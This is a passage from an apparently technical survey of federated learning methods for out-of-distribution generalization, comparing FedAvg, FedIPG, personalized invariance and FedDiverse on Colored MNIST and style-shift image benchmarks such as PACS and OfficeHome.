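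This design does not reverse the correlation at test time, although the discussion of these results gives such a reversal as the reason ordinary methods fail. In the 2019 task, red usually goes with label 1 in the training environments and with label 0 in the test environment. The nine training schemes here need not share any pairing of color and label, so red may go with 3 in one scheme and 7 in another.

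If the ten schemes never repeat a pairing, each color appears with nine different digits across the nine training schemes, so a model that guesses from color alone is right only about 11% of the time on the pooled training data. The test scheme then pairs each color with the one digit it has not appeared with before. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar digits and colors, but shape is by far the best clue in the pooled data, so the model can ignore color without losing training accuracy.

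Color can still do harm during training. A client with a single color scheme can predict its own labels perfectly from color, and many local steps would push its model toward relying on color before the server averages the clients' models.

A further experiment compares a simpler network under three kinds of coloring, and includes ERM on the pooled data.

| Colored part | Clients | Images per client | ERM (%) | FedAvg (%) | FedIPG (%) |
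|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 5 | 600 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 64.0 |
| Background | 5 | 2,000 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Both | 20 | 2,000 | 66.5 | 52.8 | 62.1 |

Hao and colleagues set a target accuracy of 60% and gave the harder versions more data to reach it, so the rows can't be compared with one another. Within each row, FedIPG beats FedAvg by 9 to 18 points. ERM does best when both parts have color, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that FedIPG's ability to ignore misleading features is still fairly weak.

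### One shared model or several

All these methods aim for a single model that relies on features stable across clients. Tang and colleagues argue that this discards too much, because a feature can differ between clients and still be stable in every situation that one client meets. They call such a feature a personalized invariance and want that client's model to keep it.

Suppose that on one client color always matches the label 90% of the time, in the training data and in all future data. Following color would give this client 90% accuracy, while the shared shape rule gives it 75%. Their method therefore trains two kinds of model. A global model $\nu^\star$ applies an invariance objective such as IRM with the clients as environments. Each client $i$ then trains its own model:

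$$\min_{\theta_i}\ \mathcal L_{\text{inv}}(\theta_i;\ \text{client } i\text{'s environments})+\beta\,\|\theta_i-\nu^\star\|^2 .$$

The first term favors features that are stable across the client's own environments. The second keeps the personal model close to the global one, because one client's data may be too limited to learn from alone.

The first term helps only if the client has data from several environments. In the simplest federated Colored MNIST, each client has one color-flip probability, so every correlation in its data looks stable. With IRMv1 as the invariance objective, the first term then has the same minimum as the plain loss, and only the pull toward the global model limits the client model's reliance on color.

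Tang and colleagues support their aim with a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much a feature reveals about the label. According to the theorem, if a fraction $p$ of the clients have a personal feature that provides $\delta$ bits, the average gain from personalization is at least $p\delta$. This can overstate the gain, because the personal feature may repeat some of what the shared one already reveals. In the example, shape provides 0.19 bits and color 0.53, but together they provide 0.60, so personalization still helps, but color adds 0.41 bits rather than 0.53.

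FedUni, a federated method from 2025, starts from a similar objection, that keeping only the features all clients share discards useful ones. But a method that keeps features because they are useful would also keep color in Colored MNIST, since color is useful to every training client. Whether that is a mistake depends on which clients are expected later.

Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, keep the single global model and change which clients train it. Their method, FedDiverse, tries to fill each round with clients whose data differ in complementary ways. Each client sends the server three numbers, which measure the imbalance of its classes, the imbalance of an attribute such as color, and the strength of the link between the two. The third is

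$$\Delta_{SC}=\frac{2I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between label $Y$ and attribute $A$, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about each one alone.

Clients don't need attribute labels for this. After a few rounds of FedAvg, each client trains a deliberately biased model that favors easy patterns. The client treats the images this model classifies correctly as the majority group and the rest as the minority group. It then uses the class with the most even split between the two groups to train a classifier for the attribute. The basic procedure assumes that the attribute has two values, as color does in the 2019 task.

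Client selection could change the outcome in one of the ten-client examples. With nine clients at $p_e=0.15$ and one at 0.9, FedAvg's target follows color. If the server picked five clients per round and always included the reversed one, the average $p_e$ would rise from 0.225 to 0.30, and the target would follow shape.

But the server can't tell from the three numbers which way a correlation points. When classes and colors are balanced, $\Delta_{SC}$ is 0.53 for both $p_e=0.1$ and $p_e=0.9$, because color is equally predictive of the label in both cases. A client with reversed colors would be the best possible partner for an ordinary one, but the server couldn't tell them apart. Selection is also limited by the variety among the available clients. If every client has a $p_e$ between 0.1 and 0.2, any selection has an average $p_e$ below 0.25.

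Németh and colleagues built seven federated image datasets with different mixtures of these imbalances, and found that FedDiverse improved the accuracy and robustness of several federated methods. They wanted a shared model that does well on every client, including those with unusual colors. Tang and colleagues wanted personal models, which are scored differently because each only has to do well on its own client's future data.

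### Tests on changes of style

FedIIR's evaluation has no colored digits, and most of FedIPG's evaluation uses rotated digits, PACS and VLCS. OfficeHome shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and PACS and DomainNet have similar mixes of styles. In the federated versions that Guo and colleagues use, each client has images from one source, and the test images come from a source that no client had.

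These images are more realistic than colored digits, but they pose a different problem. On a client that has only sketches, every image has the same style, so style can't distinguish a dog from a horse. In the pooled data, style can predict the class only to the extent that some classes are more common in some styles. A model may fail on an unseen style because the objects look unfamiliar, even if it never learned a misleading shortcut. VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, may well contain misleading backgrounds, but the dataset doesn't label them, so scores on it can't show whether a method ignored them.
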